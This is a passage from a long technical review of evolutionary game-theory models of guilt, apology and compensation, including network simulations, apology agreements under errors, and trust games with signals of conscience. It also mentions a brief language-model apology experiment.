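The second is a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, in which about half of the agents have only two links and the largest hubs have dozens. The average is four, as on the lattice. The network grows one agent at a time. Each new agent links to two existing agents, chosen with probability in proportion to the links they already have, so an agent with 20 links is ten times as likely to be chosen as an agent with two.

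Each run starts with the six strategies in equal proportions. At every step, all agents play their neighbours and add up the payoffs. Each agent then picks a neighbour at random and uses the Fermi rule with β = 1 to decide whether to copy it. A run lasts a million steps, and the reported frequencies are averages over the last 100,000. For each setting, results are averaged over 30 runs on the lattice and 200 on scale-free networks (20 on each of ten networks).

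A frequency of 50% in these results could mean that a strategy makes up half of every population, or that it takes over completely in half of the runs. The results may also depend on how often agents mutate. The code that Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han released with their data includes a mutation rate, but their article, *Evolutionary advantage of guilt*, doesn't give its value.

The main results by structure are:

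| Structure | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Social guilt survives if γs is small, and peaks near γ = c; non-social guilt dies out | The same pattern with more cooperation |
| Lattice | Social guilt dominates for γ from about 1 to 8 when γs is 0 or 0.1; some non-social guilt survives at γs of 0.1 to 1 | Unconditional cooperators dominate over a wide range; social guilt dominates when γ is high |
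| Scale-free | Much like the lattice, with slightly less cooperation at γs = 0.5 | More cooperation than on the lattice; non-social guilt is common at all the costs tried |

The range on the lattice is far wider than the 1.0 to 1.5 that Pereira and colleagues found for a well-mixed population at b = 2. Its upper end is close to 9, the well-mixed limit when checking is free.

### Why clusters protect guilt-prone agents

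Agents copy their neighbours, so strategies tend to form patches. Cooperators inside a patch mostly meet other cooperators, and defectors can exploit only those at the edge. Researchers call this effect network reciprocity.

A small piece of lattice shows how it works. Take b = 4, c = 1, γ = 1 and γs = 0. Two non-social adaptive agents (N) earn 2.6 a round from each other. When one meets an unemotional defector (D), it loses 1 and the defector earns 3.6. Defectors earn nothing from each other. Now put the two strategies side by side:

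```
N N N D D D
N N N D D D
N N N D D D
```

An N at the border has three N neighbours and one D, so it earns 3 × 2.6 − 1 = 6.8. The D next to it has one N to exploit and earns 3.6. If the D compares itself with that N, it switches to N with a probability of about 0.96. In a well-mixed population, the same D would always earn 1 unit more per round than an N.

Suppose the middle D does switch:

```
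N N N D D D
N N N N D D
N N N D D D
```

The new N has one friendly neighbour and three defectors, so it earns −0.4. The defectors above and below it can each exploit two N agents and earn 7.2. The new N will soon go back to defecting if it compares itself with either of them. Straight borders favour non-social guilt at these payoffs, but every advance makes the border uneven and gives the defectors more agents to exploit. At b = 2 and γ = 1.1, defectors do better even at a straight border, where the D earns 1.8 and the N earns 1.36.

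Social adaptive agents don't have this weakness, because a defector earns nothing from them anywhere on the network. In the second picture, a social agent in the exposed position would earn 2.6 from its one friendly neighbour and lose nothing to the other three. The defectors around it would earn 0, so they would tend to copy it.

Clusters also make checking less of a disadvantage. A social agent on a straight border has three neighbours of its own kind for every defector, while the risk-dominance test assumes equal numbers. At b = 2, it outearns the defector next to it if 3γ + 13γs < 27. With γs = 1, this holds for γ up to about 4.7, whereas no positive γ satisfies the well-mixed condition. Real borders are ragged, so this is at best a rough guide to the simulations.

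A non-social agent inside a patch of social agents never meets a defector, so it earns as much from the game as they do without losing γs. This fits the lattice results, where non-social guilt survives at b = 2 only when γs is large enough for avoiding it to make a difference.

Cimpeanu and colleagues support the clustering explanation by showing which strategies each kind of agent has as neighbours. In one example, social guilt survives on both networks at b = 4 with γ as high as 7. They picked runs that ended with a mixture of strategies, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

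### How much of this is guilt?

Networks can sustain cooperation among agents without guilt, so the effect of guilt is best judged against the same network without guilt-prone strategies. Cimpeanu and colleagues show this baseline as a dashed line in some of their plots for scale-free networks, but the text doesn't give its value or discuss how far guilt raises cooperation above it. They attribute the extra cooperation on scale-free networks at b = 4 to the success of non-social guilt. But they also cite earlier work in which these networks promoted cooperation without guilt, so some of the extra cooperation would probably have appeared anyway.

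The payoffs are a reason to be sceptical about non-social guilt in particular. Against unemotional defectors, a non-social adaptive agent is equivalent to an unconditional cooperator in a slightly worse donation game. In a ten-round match, it gives its partner b nine times, and loses c nine times and γ once. The average per round is a benefit of 0.9b for a cost of 0.9c + γ/10. With b = 4, c = 1 and γ = 1, the ratio of benefit to cost is 3.6, compared with 4 for an ordinary cooperator. At γ = 10 it is 1.9. Guilt doesn't protect these agents against defectors, and they do worse the larger γ is. If they are common on a network, it must be because of the network or their neighbours.

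Non-social guilt can still do well against other cooperative strategies, because it differs little from unconditional cooperation unless γ is high. This small difference may not matter much on a scale-free network, where a strategy's success depends a lot on whether it occupies the hubs.

The case for social guilt is stronger than the case for non-social guilt. On the lattice at b = 2, social adaptive agents dominate under conditions in which non-social ones can't hold a straight border. Both are on the same network, so the difference must come from how social agents treat defectors. As in the well-mixed model, though, this result is about conditional cooperation, and the strategies compared again don't include tit-for-tat.

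Guilt may also matter where few guilt-prone agents remain at the end. Unconditional cooperators dominate the lattice at b = 4, but they have the same trouble with uneven borders as non-social agents. In the second picture, a cooperator in the exposed position would earn 0 and the defectors beside it would earn 8. Social agents may eliminate the defectors first, and cooperators may then replace the social agents because they earn more from cooperative neighbours. If so, the final frequencies understate guilt's contribution. Running the lattice with only cooperators and defectors would test this.

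This doesn't explain why social guilt dominates at b = 4 when γ is high, since a higher γ should widen the cooperators' lead over social agents. Perhaps cooperators die out earlier in those runs, but the article doesn't report whether they do.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also ran simulations on scale-free networks with only social guilt and with only non-social guilt. Comparing the non-social runs with the guilt-free baseline would be the most direct test of whether non-social guilt increases cooperation by itself.

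### Summed payoffs and copying rules

On the scale-free networks, an agent's score is the total from all its links, so hubs have a large influence. For example, with b = 4 and γ = 1, a non-social adaptive agent with 40 neighbours, half of them like itself and half unemotional defectors, earns 20 × 2.6 − 20 × 1 = 32. One of its defecting neighbours has three links, exploits only the hub and earns 3.6. If that neighbour compares the two scores, it will almost certainly copy the hub, which then has one more cooperative partner and earns more. A defecting hub earns less when its neighbours copy it, because it no longer gains from exploiting them.

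Dividing each score by the number of links, with guilt unchanged, gives the hub 0.8 per link and the defector 1.2. The hub is then slightly more likely to copy the defector than the reverse.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2008), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved from total payoffs to payoffs per link in a model with ordinary cooperators. The advantage of scale-free networks shrank steadily, until cooperation was no higher than on regular networks. Against defectors, non-social guilt is equivalent to a slightly worse form of cooperation, so I expect much of its success on scale-free networks to disappear in the same way. Total payoffs make sense in applications where each extra partner brings extra income, but less sense where links cost something to maintain.

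Summing payoffs can't explain the lattice result as easily, since every agent there has four links. It does make selection stronger, because β = 1 with four summed payoffs has the same effect as β = 4 with the average payoffs used in the well-mixed formulas. To check whether this alone could help guilt, I put β = 4 into those formulas. At γ = 1.5 and γs = 0, the share of social guilt fell from about 51% to about 37%, so stronger selection doesn't seem to be the reason for the lattice's wider range.

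The copying rule may matter more. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) studied the one-shot donation game under weak selection, where payoffs have only a small effect on copying. They found that selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds k, the average number of neighbours. In their model, a randomly chosen agent gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to replace it. If an agent instead compares itself with one neighbour, as under the Fermi rule, weak selection does not favour cooperation on the network, however large b/c is.

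With four neighbours (k = 4), neither b/c = 2 nor b/c = 4 exceeds k, so ordinary cooperation would fail even under the more favourable rule. Non-social guilt has an even lower ratio. These results are consistent with the guilt simulations, where selection is strong and some agents cooperate conditionally. But they suggest rerunning the simulations with a smaller β and other copying rules before drawing conclusions about networks in general.

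### Experiments with people

Experimental evidence that networks help people cooperate is mixed. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro et al., 2012) reports an experiment in which more than 1,200 people played with their neighbours on either a lattice or a network with very unequal numbers of links. Cooperation was about the same on both, and similar to that in earlier experiments without a network. People responded to what their neighbours had done and paid little attention to how much those neighbours had earned. This is a problem for the simulations, in which strategies spread only because agents compare payoffs.

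Rand, Nowak and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). Cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours, and declined otherwise. The guilt simulations don't meet that condition at either value of b.

Neither experiment measured guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite a study by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au in which inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An experiment that induced guilt in some players on a network, and let them see whether their neighbours felt it too, would be a much closer test of the model.

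## Apology and compensation after mistakes

The guilt-prone agents described so far never defect by accident, but real partners make mistakes, and even a low error rate badly damages strategies that retaliate. Pereira and colleagues' earlier models of apology, in which an offender compensates its victim, address this problem.

### How one mistake spreads

Rosenstock and O'Connor give the example of two partners who share meat after every hunt. One day, one is especially hungry and keeps the meat. The other refuses to share after the next hunt, the first retaliates, and they lose an arrangement that suited both.

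Two tit-for-tat players behave in exactly this way. Suppose that A defects by mistake in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| A earns | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| B earns | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

From round 3 on, they take turns exploiting each other. If the match lasts ten rounds, each earns 6 instead of 10.

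A second mistake restores cooperation if the player about to retaliate cooperates by accident, but if the player about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect in every round until someone slips again. Over a very long match, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves, however rare the mistakes are. Each player therefore averages a payoff of 0.5 per round, half of what steady cooperation would bring.

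Some unemotional strategies recover better. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a partner's defection with some fixed probability, which eventually ends the retaliation. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if it did well and changes it otherwise. After A's mistake, A has earned 2, so it defects again, and B has lost 1, so it switches to defection. Both then earn nothing, so both switch and cooperation resumes in round 5. But against an unconditional defector, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates every second round, so it loses 0.5 a round on average.

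An apology could settle a mistake before the next round. Okamoto's *The evolution of punishment and apology* models both behaviours in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its abstract mentions reports of apology-like behaviour between primates that have just fought. The group that later modelled guilt added an agreement made in advance.

### Agreements with a price for breaking them

In a 2013 conference paper, *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues studied a strategy that proposes an agreement to cooperate before the first round. The proposer pays an arrangement cost, ε, if its partner accepts. If the partner refuses, the two don't play. Under the agreement, a player that defects against a cooperating partner owes that partner an apology in the form of a payment, m. (The paper uses γ for this payment, but γ is the guilt cost above.) If the offender doesn't apologize,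 the agreement ends and the offender must pay compensation, δ.

With probability α, a player makes the opposite of the move it intended. After each round, the match continues with probability ω, so a match lasts ten rounds on average when ω = 0.9.

| Strategy | Response to a proposal | Intended move | After its own defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proposer | Accepts, and makes proposals itself | Cooperate | Pays m |
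| Unconditional cooperator | Accepts | Cooperate | Pays m |
| Pure defector | Refuses | Defect | Has no agreement to break |
| Defaulter | Accepts | Defect | Refuses to apologise and owes δ |
| Paying cheat | Accepts | Defect | Pays m every time |

Han and colleagues call the last two "fake apologisers" and "fake committers".

The victim doesn't need to know whether a defection was deliberate. At an error rate of 5%, an honest player owes an apology about once in twenty rounds, while a paying cheat owes one nearly every round. The payment therefore has to exceed c, for the same reason that the guilt cost must exceed c to keep out non-adaptive agents. With the arrangement cost and errors included, honest proposers are risk-dominant over paying cheats when

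$$m > c + \frac{3\varepsilon(1-\omega)}{4(1-2\alpha)}$$

For b = 2, c = 1, ε = 1, ω = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the minimum is about 1.08. Han and colleagues call an apology sincere if it is costly enough, so sincerity here depends only on the apology's cost.

To beat pure defectors, honest proposers need an arrangement cost below

$$\frac{2(b-c)(1-2\alpha)}{1-\omega}$$

which is 18 with the same numbers. The cost is easy to bear because a proposer pays it once and then benefits for the whole match. Defaulters set a minimum for δ as well, and this minimum rises with m. One reason is that an honest player who slips pays m to its partner even if that partner is a defaulter, so generous apologies subsidise defaulters a little.

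With m = 2 and δ = 2.5, Han and colleagues found that the population was in the following states:

| | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players that apologise | 75% | 23% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperators that never apologise | not included | 2% |
| Pure defectors | 10% | 18% |
| Defaulters | 6% | 48% |
| Paying cheats | 5% | 8% |

Strategies that intend to cooperate therefore dominate the population 79% of the time with agreements and 25% of the time without them. As in the guilt models, defectors usually return after unconditional cooperators have spread. Unconditional cooperators accept proposals but never pay to arrange an agreement, and a single unconditional cooperator is 1.4 times as likely as a neutral mutant to take over a population of honest proposers.

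Agreements probably help less than the two columns suggest. Han and colleagues describe a relationship as over once an offender refuses to apologise. But in their payoffs, an honest player defects for only one round after a refusal and then cooperates again, so a defaulter can exploit it every second round. If the break were permanent and nobody made errors, apologisers without an agreement would be risk-dominant over defaulters once b/c exceeded about 1.2. Han and colleagues state a threshold of 6, and their payoff table gives about 3.4.

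Han and colleagues also tested honest proposers against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, which were not included in the guilt models. The proposers were the most common strategy at every error rate shown, up to 20%. When they were removed, pure defectors took over. But the proposers benefit from a rule that forces defaulters to pay compensation δ, and guilt-prone agents have no such enforcement. The model doesn't specify who enforces the payment, and the arrangement cost has to cover the enforcement.

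### When revenge gives way to forgiveness

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) let players continue the match after an agreement had broken down. A player's strategy determines whether it proposes, accepts or refuses agreements, and whether it cooperates or defects within them. It also determines whether the player always cooperates, always defects, plays tit-for-tat or plays the reverse of tit-for-tat when no agreement is in force. In a second stage, the researchers added a fourth part to the strategy, which determines whether the player apologises.

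In the baseline model without apology, a single defection ends the agreement, which lasts 1/(1 − ω(1 − α)²) rounds on average, where ω is the probability of another round and α is each player's error rate. At ω = 0.9, this is about 8.5 rounds with an error rate of 1%, but only 3.7 rounds with an error rate of 10%, so at the higher rate players lose most of the agreement's value to accidents.

The most successful strategy in this stage proposed an agreement, cooperated while it lasted and defected in every round after it broke. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. It did better than returning to tit-for-tat or refusing to play on. When error rates were high, proposers could resist pure defectors only in the versions where they kept playing after an agreement broke.

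In the version where players always continued the match, cooperation reached about 60% with agreements and revenge, more than in a population without agreements. Revenge rules out any repair, but it can still increase cooperation because the alternative in this population is often plain defection.

Apology changes the result because a payment of m keeps the agreement alive. McCullough (2015), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, described it as an additional cost on top of the fine for breaking the agreement. In the model it replaces the fine, so an offender either pays m and stays, or pays δ and leaves. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 4, the size of the payment decides which strategy does best:

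| Apology payment | Most successful strategy |
|---|---|
| Less than c | Cheats that defect and apologise every time |
| Between c and δ | Honest proposers that apologise and forgive |
| Above δ, up to about 7 at a 10% error rate | Still honest proposers that apologise, but less common |
| Higher still | Honest proposers that take revenge |

An offender may reasonably pay more than δ, because paying also preserves the rest of the agreement. But if the payment m is large enough, honest players that never apologise have an advantage, because they collect m each time an apologetic partner slips and pay only δ when they slip themselves. In *When Apology Is Sincere, Cooperation Evolves, Even When Mistakes Occur Frequently*, a short account of the same work, Lenaerts, Han and colleagues recommend a payment slightly above c and well below δ.

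The lower limit matters more in practice, because an apology that is too small is worse than none. When m is less than c, cheats apologize to keep their partners in the agreement, and cooperation falls below the level that revenge alone achieves. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues put the exact limit at c against cheats that propose agreements and at c + 3ε/4 against cheats that only accept them. With their arrangement cost of ε = 0.25, the second limit is about 1.19. That calculation counts the whole arrangement cost in one round. If players spread it over ten rounds, as in the 2013 formula, the limit is only about 1.02.

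Forgiveness matters most at high error rates, when it saves many agreements that revenge would end. At a 10% error rate, a payment above c raised cooperation considerably. The same pattern appeared at 1%, but apologising had a smaller advantage over revenge because there were fewer mistakes to repair. Apology also mattered less when b/c was very low.

In another version, each agent had its own apology payment and its own minimum payment for forgiving others. Agents that demanded more than they offered always did badly, because two such agents never accepted each other's apologies and their agreements broke at the first mistake. Agents that offered too much also disappeared. The payments that survived were in the same range as before, and the range narrowed as errors became more common.

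### Mixed populations, groups and other games

The calculations so far assume that one strategy takes over completely before another appears. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) used a method that also allows lasting mixtures, but found none in repeated games. Apology did well whenever there were errors, and the exact error rate made little difference. When the payment was about c or less, the only cheats that took over were acceptors, who leave the arrangement cost to others.

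Acceptors are more helpful in single-round games. If proposers must give up ε before they know whether a partner will accept, they can keep pure defectors out only by coexisting with honest acceptors. Without the acceptors, defectors take over. At ε = 0.25 and b − c = 1, the mixture is 75% proposers and 25% acceptors.

In *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues studied repeated public goods games in which a group can expel a member that doesn't contribute. Cooperators preferred not to expel offenders, or to expel them only briefly, unless expulsion cost very little and there were no fines. Cooperation lasted only if offenders paid to repair the damage immediately after defecting. The abstract gives no figures for this result.

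Compensation also appears in agreements where nobody has done anything wrong. These payments share out a gain and have little to do with guilt. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020), two players have to make different choices, one of which earns more, and the player with the better role compensates the other for keeping to the agreement. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) has the same arrangement between firms that choose technologies.

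In the apology models, a partner automatically forgives a sufficient payment, but language-model agents don't always do so. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, paired copies of the same model, told one that it had just exploited the other, and let it apologise and take over some of its victim's penalty points. GPT-5.5 compensated its victim in 29 of 30 trials, and both agents cooperated after every payment. Mistral Large 3 compensated its victim in all 30 trials, but both agents cooperated afterwards in only one. The agents chose their own payments, so the experiment can't show whether paying caused the cooperation.

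### A payment to the victim and a loss that benefits nobody

O'Connor counts both gifts and self-punishment as losses that can make an apology believable. They are similar for the offender, but only a gift compensates the victim, and this difference affects which strategies survive.

Take a ten-round match with b = 2 and c = 1 in which one player defects once by mistake. The offender then either punishes itself by 1.5 or pays its victim 1.5, and in both cases the victim forgives it:

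| Response to the mistake | Offender earns | Victim earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-punishment of 1.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 17.5 |
| Payment of 1.5 to the victim | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19 |

In both cases, the victim has a reason to forgive, because the remaining rounds of cooperation are worth more than retaliation. After one mistake between honest partners, the victim would benefit from forgiving even without the payment.

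The choice between self-punishment and compensation makes a much larger difference to the partner of a persistent cheat. A cheat that defects in all ten rounds and gives up 1.5 each time earns 5 under either rule. Its partner loses 10 if the cheat punishes itself, but earns 5 if the cheat gives the 1.5 to the partner each time. That is less than the partner would have earned with an honest player, but more than it would have earned by not playing.

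If such cheats share a population with honest players, and two cheats owe each other nothing, then under the payment rule an honest player averages 1 a round with another honest player and 0.5 with a cheat. A cheat averages 0.5 with an honest player and 0 with another cheat. Honest players do better by 0.5 whoever they meet, so even a few can spread. Under self-punishment, an honest player loses 1 a round to every cheat, and honest players do better than cheats only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

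Pereira and colleagues avoid this problem in their guilt model by making cheats also punish themselves when they cheat each other. This restores the honest players' lead of 0.5 but also lets unemotional defectors replace the cheats.

In a population of honest apologisers, each agent receives as much as it pays in the long run, so larger payments don't lower the population's average payoff. Self-punishment always lowers it, because no other agent receives what the guilty agent loses. This difference is probably part of the reason apology works over a wide range of payments in these models, while guilt in a well-mixed population works only when its cost is close to c. Han and colleagues found that the best payment under an agreement rises steadily with b/c, whereas without agreements it levels off.

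### What guilt adds to a required apology

One view is that guilt adds nothing to these models except a motive to pay. Paying has the same effect on the payoffs whether the offender acts from remorse, habit or a programmed rule. An offender bound by an agreement already has a selfish motive. In the 2013 settings, apologising costs 2 and refusing costs 2.5, so apologising is the better choice even without counting future rounds. Without an agreement, a player in a cooperative match with ω = 0.9 can expect nine more rounds worth about 1 each, so it also has a good reason to pay 2.

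Guilt puts an agent at a disadvantage if the agent punishes itself as well as compensating its partner after a mistake. If γ is the payoff lost with each self-punishment, then at a 5% error rate the agent earns about 0.05γ less per round than an unemotional agent that only compensates, and it gets nothing more from its partner. A guilt-prone agent can avoid this loss if compensating its partner relieves its guilt. It then earns the same as the unemotional agent, so selection favours neither.

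Pereira and colleagues planned to add guilt to the apology model and expected it to have a greater effect. A guilt-prone offender would offer a supplement to the ordinary apology, and its partner would forgive it more readily.

The version with personal payments gives some reason to doubt their prediction, because agents could already offer more than others did and overly expensive apologies died out. An extra payment helps only if the victim would have refused the ordinary one. Guilt could still help if partners treated it as evidence about future conduct, but the extra payment would then matter only as proof of that guilt.

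Guilt might make a clearer difference when nobody notices the wrong, but in all the apology models victims see every defection. Pereira and colleagues describe guilt as private, whereas shame depends on being caught. A guilt-prone agent might therefore compensate a partner that had no idea it had been cheated. People would probably admire this, but it would lower the agent's payoff without averting any retaliation, since the partner had no plans to retaliate. An agent that apologised only when caught would earn more, unless others could recognise the guilt-prone agent beforehand and preferred to deal with it.

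## Guilt anticipated before acting, and how visible it must be

An agent may also avoid cheating because it expects to feel guilty, and then it has nothing to apologise for. But it gives up the gains from cheating, so in a single round of the donation game against random partners it always does worse than an unemotional agent. If guilt-prone agents could recognise one another and refuse to deal with anyone else, they would earn 1 each, while the unemotional agents, left to deal with each other, would earn nothing.

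*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) makes this argument with the example of a blush. A blush may give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank models market failures in which people need to commit themselves to actions that will later seem unattractive. For example, a lender who can't monitor borrowers would prefer one who would feel terrible about defaulting.

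An agent whose conscience nobody can detect gives up the same gains from cheating as one whose conscience is visible, but attracts no extra partners. Detection must also be hard to fool, because an agent gains most by looking like a blusher and cheating anyway. People also learn about each other through gossip. O'Connor cites an estimate that gossip and "reputation management" take up 60–70% of human conversation. But people learn from gossip what someone did in the past, while a blush could help even a stranger with no history.

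### A conscience that evolves

The economist Werner Güth and the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt studied the same problem with a trust game. The truster moves first. If it refuses to deal, both players earn s. If it trusts, the trustee can either reward the trust, which earns both players r, or exploit it, which earns the trustee 1 and the truster 0. The payoffs satisfy 1 > r > s > 0, so a purely selfish trustee exploits, and a truster who foresees this refuses.

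The model represents conscience as a number m added to the trustee's payoff from exploiting trust. A trustee rewards trust if 1 + m is less than r, so m must be negative and greater in size than 1 − r, the gain from exploiting. Behaviour depends only on whether m passes this threshold, so the model needs only two types of trustee, trustworthy and untrustworthy.

Economists call this method the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents choose rationally according to their own preferences, which include m, but types spread according to material payoffs alone. A conscience can therefore spread only if it changes what agents do or how others treat them.

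If trusters can't tell the types apart, they trust everyone when the trustworthy share exceeds s/r and nobody when it is lower. Above s/r, untrustworthy trustees earn 1 and trustworthy ones earn only r, so the trustworthy share falls. Below s/r, nobody trusts, so both types earn the same and the shares stop changing. If trusters occasionally trust by mistake, however, untrustworthy trustees profit from the mistakes and the trustworthy share falls to zero, according to *Competition or Co-operation* (Güth and Kliemt, 1994), as cited in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000).

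### A worked example with an imperfect signal

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If the truster trusts and the trustee honours that trust, both get 1. If the trustee betrays it, the trustee gets 2 and the truster gets −1. If the truster refuses to trust, both get 0. (This is the game above with s = 1/3 and r = 2/3, on a different scale.) Guilt-prone trustees always honour trust and unemotional ones always betray it. Before deciding, the truster sees a signal of whether the trustee is guilt-prone, and the signal is correct with probability q.

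Suppose that trusters follow the signal. A guilt-prone trustee wins trust with probability q and earns 1 each time, for an average of q. An unemotional trustee wins trust only when the signal is wrong, but then earns 2, for an average of 2(1 − q). Guilt-prone trustees do better when

$$q > 2(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A signal that is right 60% of the time can still help trusters, but guilt-prone trustees earn less than unemotional ones (0.6 versus 0.8).

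Whether trusters should follow the signal depends on x, the share of trustees that are guilt-prone. After a good signal, a trustee is more likely than not to be guilt-prone if xq > (1 − x)(1 − q), which simplifies to x > 1 − q. After a bad signal, the trustee is still more likely than not to be guilt-prone if x > q. At q = 0.8, trusters therefore behave in three different ways:

| Guilt-prone share x | What trusters do | Guilt-prone trustee earns | Unemotional trustee earns |
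|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Follow the signal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.8 | Trust everyone | 1 | 2 |

The share of guilt-prone trustees settles at 0.8 from any starting point above 0.2. At that share, trusters who see a bad signal do equally well by heeding or ignoring it, and the two kinds of trustee earn the same if trusters ignore two bad signals in seven. Guilt-prone trustees can't take over completely, because once they are common enough, trusters have no reason to heed the signal, and unemotional trustees can exploit that.

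When the share of guilt-prone trustees is below 0.2, a trustee who shows the signal of guilt-proneness probably lacks the trait, even if the signal is fairly accurate. Guilt-proneness would therefore have trouble spreading from a single mutant, even with a signal accurate enough to sustain it once it is common.

When being trusted earns a guilt-prone trustee 1 and an unemotional trustee, who cheats, 2, mistaking an unemotional trustee for a guilt-prone one harms guilt-prone trustees' prospects twice as much as the reverse error. If trusters follow a signal that correctly identifies 90% of guilt-prone trustees but also mistakes half of the unemotional ones for guilt-prone, guilt-prone trustees earn 0.9 on average and unemotional ones earn 1. If the signal identifies only 60% of guilt-prone trustees but is wrong about just 20% of the unemotional ones, guilt-prone trustees earn 0.6 and unemotional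 ones earn 0.4.

### When trusters have to pay to inspect

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg mainly studied what happens when getting information about partners lowers an agent's payoff. In their model, only some agents inherit the ability to detect trustworthiness, and having it reduces their payoff. This ability evolves together with conscience. Cimpeanu and colleagues later included a similar payoff reduction, γs, for reading a partner's guilt.

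In the worked example, a perfect test that lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 each turn it plays truster is worth using only when the guilt-prone share is between 0.1 and 0.9. Above that range the agent does better to trust without testing, and below it to refuse without testing. With the same reduction in payoff, the 80% signal is worth using only between 0.3 and 0.7, and if the reduction is 0.3 or more, it is never worth using.

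Güth and colleagues found that when detection reduces an agent's payoff by a small enough amount, there is one mixture at which neither trait has an advantage. In the example with the perfect test, half of the agents are inspectors and 90% are guilt-prone. With the 80% signal, about 71% are inspectors and 70% are guilt-prone.

But the population doesn't settle at this mixture. When inspectors are common, cheats do badly and guilt-prone agents multiply. Inspection then becomes a waste of money, so inspectors decline and cheats return until inspection pays again. The population repeats this cycle indefinitely without getting closer to the mixture. Güth and colleagues show that the cycling doesn't depend on their simple linear equations, but it does require the success of each trait to depend only on how common the other is.

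The result is different if agents choose whether to inspect, as Güth and Kliemt had assumed in a 1995 paper. Güth and colleagues compare the two models. Depending on where it starts, the population can then settle at a stable mixture of trustworthy and untrustworthy agents or end up with no trustworthy agents. For some payoffs and inspection costs, the second outcome is the only stable one. Agents that choose can stop inspecting as soon as it becomes unprofitable, while agents that inherit the ability must bear its cost until their type has declined.

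Güth and colleagues suggest that "zealots" could help a population out of the low-trust state. Zealots hate being exploited so much that they inspect trustees even when inspection costs more than it saves. They find the few trustworthy trustees and deal with them, which gives those trustees a small advantage. If trustworthy trustees become common enough, inspection becomes worthwhile for other trusters too. But the advantage disappears if other trusters trust by mistake too often, and a misleading signal can also cancel it.

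### Guilt in the utility function or in the payoff

Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, add anticipated guilt directly to each agent's utility. An agent gives every outcome s a moral score I(s). Its guilt is the difference between the score of the actual outcome and the score of the best outcome it could have brought about, given what its partner did. With λ for the strength of the agent's aversion to guilt, its utility is

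$$U^*(s) = U(s) + \lambda\left[I(s) - \max_{a} I(a, s_{\text{partner}})\right]$$

The term in brackets is zero if the agent did the best it could by its own standards, and negative otherwise.

Gaudou and colleagues compare two moral standards in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. One, based on the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, scores an outcome by the sum of the two payoffs. Defecting lowers the sum by 1 whatever the partner does, so agents always cooperate if their λ is above 1 and always defect if it is below 1. The agents least averse to guilt earn the most because they exploit the others.

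The other standard, based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, scores an outcome by the lower of the two payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator reduces the lower payoff from 2 to 0, which produces guilt of 2λ. Defecting against a defector produces no guilt, because cooperating would have reduced the lower payoff from 1 to 0. An agent with λ above 1/2 therefore prefers to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Under this standard, guilt-averse agents earned more on average than agents without guilt.

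This is close to the distinction between private and social guilt, but here the difference comes from a moral principle. The agents can't see each other's λ. Each one expects its partner to cooperate as often as it has in their past encounters, and chooses accordingly. With λ = 1, the payoffs imply that an agent cooperates only if it expects cooperation more than two-thirds of the time. Repeated play can therefore replace visible guilt, but only for partners who meet often enough to learn what to expect. Gaudou and colleagues suggest future work in which opponents can perceive an agent's guilt aversion.

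The simulation by Gaudou and colleagues has one agent for each level of λ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. These levels never change, so nothing evolves, although they conclude that Rawlsian values are the ones that emerge "from an evolutionary point of view". About 95 of the 101 agents have λ above 1/2, so conditional cooperators mostly meet other conditional cooperators. Gaudou and colleagues leave open how many guilt-averse agents it would take to sustain cooperation.

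When they compare agents' earnings, they count only the payoffs from the game and leave out guilt, as Güth and Kliemt do with m. Under the Harsanyi standard, an agent with λ = 10 earns as much as one with λ = 2, because guilt always deters both and so never has to take effect. In the models of Pereira and colleagues, by contrast, guilt reduces an agent's payoff, and guilt-prone agents die out if the guilt cost γ is too high.

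A model that included errors could combine the two approaches. If an agent sometimes defected by accident and the guilt it then felt reduced its payoff, stronger guilt would reduce the payoff more. Selection should then favour guilt just strong enough to deter cheating. None of the models here combines anticipation with a real loss of payoff in this way.

### When agents can hide their preferences

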